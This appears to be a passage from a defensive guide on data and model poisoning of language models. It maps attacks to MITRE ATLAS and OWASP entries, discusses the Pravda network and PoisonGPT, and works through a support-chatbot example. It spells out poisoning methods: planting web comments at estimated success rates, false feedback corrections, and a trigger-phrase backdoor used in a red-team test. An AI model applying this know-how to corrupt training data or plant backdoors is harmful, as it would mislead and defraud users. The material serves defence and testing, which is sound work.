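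Graf and colleagues also estimated how often poison posted as comments on other people's websites would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters of an open training dataset called Dolma 3. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent per page tried. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. The attacker might need to try more pages, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, some of which block automated comments.

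Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the planted opinions, so it would probably weaken the 250-document attack but do much less against propaganda. The researchers also recommend treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls for sudden additions. Hu and colleagues put more trust in checking an agent's commands before they run, because that works whatever the trigger is.

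### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Some commentators concluded that Russia was "grooming" language models by filling their training data with propaganda. A memorandum by INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, lists the network among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. The list is weak evidence that the network is such a case, because it also includes the "Wikipedia and LAION attacks", which Carlini and colleagues never carried out.

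NewsGuard's result does not show that training was the cause. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and one that finds a Pravda article can repeat it even if its training data contained nothing from the network. That would be retrieval poisoning, which falls outside AML.T0020. Alyukov and colleagues argued for this kind of explanation in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in August 2025. In their smaller audit, only about 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation. Chatbots mostly cited the network on narrow questions that few reliable sources had covered, a situation known as a "data void".

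The two audits used different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A better test would ask the same model the same questions with web search switched off. If the false claims disappeared, search would be the likely cause. Otherwise, training would be the better explanation, although the model could have learned the claims from other sites that spread the same stories.

The experiment by Graf and colleagues makes it plausible that training influenced the chatbots' answers, since planted opinions shifted their models before fine-tuning. But most of that shift disappeared after fine-tuning, and they did not study the Pravda network. On present evidence, web search explains the chatbots' answers better than training does. A problem with web search is also easier to fix, since a company can block a site from its search results without retraining the model.

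## OWASP's data poisoning entry and how security teams use both lists

Many security teams first come across data poisoning in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a much shorter list than ATLAS. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks. The Top 10 covers applications built on large language models (LLMs) and should help developers, data scientists and security staff set priorities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. ATLAS divides an attack into steps, while an OWASP entry groups related problems under one heading, with example scenarios and advice on prevention.

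### From LLM03 to LLM05

The entry has had a different number in each edition. It began in 2023 as LLM03, "Training Data Poisoning", and became LLM04:2025, "Data and Model Poisoning", in the second edition. The third edition, released in early August 2026, lists it as LLM05:2026 under the same name. "LLM04" is therefore ambiguous without a year, because it means "Supply Chain" in the 2026 edition. The list's main page on OWASP's website still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide on a Taiwanese technology site.

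The second edition widened the entry considerably. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings.) The entry also covers model files from public repositories, which may contain a backdoor or ordinary malware. In one of its scenarios, an attacker biases a model's answers through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads. Prompt injection doesn't alter the model's training, and ATLAS has a separate technique for it. A team that filed such a case as poisoning could waste days searching its training data for the cause.

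The 2026 text is broader. The security company Vectra AI quotes it in *Data poisoning* as covering attacks and failures in which "an adversary (or unsafe process)" manipulates data or models. OWASP's entry therefore includes accidents, while AML.T0020 covers only the actions of adversaries. According to Eric, the entry also covers continual learning and the documents that a retrieval system takes in.

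Poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth in 2026, but this is weak evidence that the risk has declined. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of each score and incident data the rest. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Vectra AI points out that corrupted training data hardly appears in those databases, because they record flaws in released software. The incident data therefore probably understates poisoning.

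### Where the two lists differ

| | OWASP, 2026 edition | MITRE ATLAS, release 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | A risk to an application | One step in an attack |
| Systems covered | Applications built on language models | Predictive, generative and agentic AI |
| Tampering with training data | LLM05 | AML.T0020 |
| Editing a model's weights | LLM05 | AML.T0018.000 |
| Taking in a poisoned dataset or model | LLM04 and LLM05 | AML.T0010.002 (data), AML.T0010.003 (models) |
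| Retrieval poisoning | LLM09, partly LLM05 | AML.T0070 |
| Accidental damage | Included | Excluded |

This OWASP list does not cover image classifiers or malware detectors. OWASP has a separate draft list for machine learning in general, which treats data poisoning (ML02:2023) and model poisoning (ML10:2023) as two risks.

Retrieval poisoning is the hardest entry to match between the two lists. ATLAS has a separate technique for it, "RAG Poisoning", named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. OWASP covers it mainly under LLM09:2026, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" (LLM08 in the 2025 edition). But LLM05:2026 also covers document intake, so two teams could correctly file the same incident under different OWASP entries.

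OWASP's cross-references don't resolve this. The 2025 entry pointed to AML.T0018, the parent of "Poison AI Model", according to its Japanese translation, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*. A reader who followed that reference would have missed AML.T0020, the closest match for tampered training data. The 2026 edition replaced such references with a single appendix covering nine frameworks, but for this risk it links only to ATLAS tactics, so teams have to choose the techniques themselves.

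### PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, shows why the choice matters. The researchers made GPT-J-6B, an open language model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon by editing its weights directly, without poisoned training data. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public repository for models and datasets, under a name that resembled the original developer's. Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original model's by 0.1 per cent, but ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so there was little reason to expect it to expose a false claim about the Moon.

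OWASP cites PoisonGPT under "Data and Model Poisoning". MITRE classifies the edit to the model as AML.T0018.000, and the case (AML.CS0019) has no link to AML.T0020. Both classifications are correct, but only MITRE's indicates the right repair. A company that had downloaded PoisonGPT would not have found the cause by searching its training data, but comparing the file's hash with the original model's would have exposed the change.

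If the false fact instead arrives in a company's own fine-tuning data, the company has no clean version of the finished model to compare it with, and checking its hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since training. The company has to find the bad records, remove them and retrain from an earlier model.

### The seven mitigations for AML.T0020

MITRE ATLAS links seven mitigations to the technique. It describes each in a sentence or two and does not rank them.

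| Mitigation | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001) | Keeps datasets private, because attackers can target published ones | Does nothing about data the company takes from others |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) | Stops unauthorised people from altering stored data | The attacker submits data through a form open to everyone |
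| Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | Looks for altered records and labels | The poison reads like ordinary text and has correct labels |
| Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | Tests the trained model for signs of poisoning | The tests do not include the trigger |
| AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023) | Lists the components of a system so that users can spot untrustworthy ones | A trusted component contains poison |
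| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) | Records where data came from and who changed it | The data was bad at its source |
| AI Red Team (AML.M0035) | Plants controlled poison to test the other defences | The real attacker uses a method the team did not try |

Access control is the most familiar of these to a security team, but it is still a weak point in practice. In a 2023 exercise recorded in ATLAS (AML.CS0028), researchers found more than 8,000 misconfigured private container registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. About 70 per cent let outsiders write to them, and the registries held over 1,000 different AI models. Anyone with write access could have replaced a model without poisoning any data.

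Provenance records and bills of materials show where data or a model came from, but not whether it is safe. Digital signatures have the same limit. If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature will still be valid.

The list also has gaps. MITRE links signature checks (AML.M0014) to AML.T0010.002, the supply chain entry for data, but not to AML.T0020. A team that looks up only the poisoning entry will miss this obvious check on downloaded datasets. None of the seven mitigations controls what a model does once it is in service. ATLAS has such controls but links them to other techniques. One is human approval before an agent uses a tool (AML.M0029), which may be the only defence left if the agent has an undetected backdoor.

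OWASP's 2025 entry lists ten preventive measures, several of which overlap with MITRE's. It adds version control for datasets, vetting of data suppliers, and monitoring of both training and outputs. Two of the ten need more caution. One is storing user-supplied information in a searchable database instead of training on it, so that staff can correct it without retraining. This makes repairs much easier, but it replaces the risk of training data poisoning with the risk of retrieval poisoning. In PoisonedRAG, an experiment that Vectra AI summarises, attacks using five malicious texts per question succeeded 90 per cent of the time against a database of millions of texts.

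OWASP also names federated learning as a technique for testing robustness. Federated learning is a way for many participants to train a shared model without pooling their data, not a way to test it, and a hostile participant can send harmful updates.

### D3FEND and government guidance

D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through "digital artifacts", which are things such as files, processes and network traffic that both affect. As of 24 August 2026, MITRE had defined no artifacts for AML.T0020 or for D3FEND's *Poison AI Model*, although files and databases are obvious candidates. D3FEND therefore cannot infer any defences for either technique.

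The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a more precise vocabulary in its March 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2e2025. The taxonomy separates poisoning from evasion (fooling a finished model) and privacy attacks, and treats clean-label poisoning as a subcategory of poisoning. NIST published a draft of a new taxonomy on 9 November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) arranges attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

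The attacker's capabilities are the most useful part for a threat model. Checking captions against pictures is more likely to catch someone who buys an expired domain, and cannot edit the captions, than someone who publishes a whole dataset. ATLAS would classify both attacks as AML.T0020.

The US agencies CISA and the NSA published guidance on AI data security with international partners in May 2025. It sets out ten practices for protecting data throughout its life, such as checking integrity with hashes and signing revisions. It also names split-view and frontrunning poisoning, the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, so a team can cite official guidance when asking for time to verify downloads. The guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning. That requirement will not apply before December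 2027, and an ordinary customer support chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a home router company fine-tunes its support chatbot every month on 20,000 answers that customers have corrected through a feedback form and 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from a public repository. An attacker wants the chatbot to send customers to a fraudulent helpline.

The feedback form is the first entry point. Submitting false corrections is AML.T0020, and the route, as with Tay, is AML.T0010.002. OWASP lists the risk as LLM05:2026. Attackers have tried something similar before, with at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between November 2017 and early 2018, according to a CSO Online report cited by Vectra AI.

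Password controls hardly help, because the attacker can be a genuine customer. The company can limit each account to five corrections a month, so an attacker would need 50 accounts to place 250 in one month. It can also send every correction that contains a phone number, link or payment instruction to staff for review. If it stores the account and date with each correction, it can later remove everything from a suspicious group of accounts.

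The downloaded dataset is the second entry point. Tampering with it is again AML.T0020, publishing it is AML.T0115.000, and the company's download is AML.T0010.002. OWASP's "Supply Chain" entry, LLM04:2026, applies alongside LLM05:2026. The company should record the exact version it uses and check the publisher's hash, which will reveal later changes but not poison that was there from the start. It should also open the files on an isolated machine. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its processing machines, though the attack poisoned no model.

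If 50 of the 50,000 pairs contain poison, someone who reads 200 at random has only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Searching all the pairs for phone numbers takes less work and is much more likely to find the poison, unless the attacker has written the number out in words.

The company should also filter the chatbot's answers before they reach customers, blocking any phone number that isn't on an approved list. This control is not among MITRE's seven, and it works whether the number came from feedback, the dataset, edited weights or a retrieved document. It would not stop bad advice that contains no number, such as telling customers to switch off their firewall. If the chatbot could also run commands on a customer's router, the company would need to restrict those commands too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets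 and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

#### Testing the controls

MITRE's red-team mitigation calls for planting controlled poison in a representative data pipeline. A team will probably have to design this test itself. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners have begun writing scripted attacks for such exercises, but their example is prompt injection against a chatbot.

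The company could run the test on a private copy of its pipeline. One group plants 50 corrections from ten accounts, five from each to stay within the per-account limit. The corrections answer questions about refunds with a fictitious phone number. The group also plants 50 pairs in the downloaded dataset that give the number only when a question contains "qx7-lumen". A second group applies the usual controls without knowing what to look for.

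The company then trains three models, one on clean data, one on the planted data without controls, and one on the planted data with controls. It switches off the phone number filter, which could hide a failure of the data controls, and asks each model 200 ordinary questions about refunds and 200 questions that contain the trigger. A separate run should test the filter.

The test needs the model trained without controls as a baseline. If that model never gives the fictitious number, the poison was too weak and the test provides no evidence about the controls. If it gives the number in 120 of the 200 refund answers and the model trained with controls gives it in four, the controls have cut the rate from 60 to 2 per cent. That is a large improvement, but if 10,000 customers ask about refunds each month, 200 of them would still get the wrong number.

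If the protected model gives the number in none of 200 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The company should therefore set its pass mark and the number of questions before it starts. It should also count the genuine corrections that the controls reject, because discarding 1,000 of 20,000 would be a substantial loss. Finally, staff should try to trace the planted records, remove them and restore the previous model within a fixed time, such as one working day.

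#### What the mapping leaves open

The company can use the identifiers to decide which attacks to consider, but not to judge how likely they are. Neither the "Realized" label nor OWASP's ranking measures likelihood, and such figures may not exist. Vectra AI looked for a measured rate of data poisoning in several large industry surveys and in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and found none. The company has to estimate the likelihood from its own circumstances, such as how easily strangers can open accounts and how much a fraudster could earn from a fake helpline.

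Neither list supplies a detection rule. Security software cannot recognise a false correction by watching network traffic, but it can report an unusual login to the data store or a sudden burst of corrections from new accounts. The company would have to use its own records to decide what counts as unusual.

A completed mapping is also poor proof of coverage. The company could truthfully mark "Sanitize Training Data" as done after a search for phone numbers that would miss a planted preference for one brand of router. An auditor should ask for the results of the planted-record test, including which kinds of poison the team tried.
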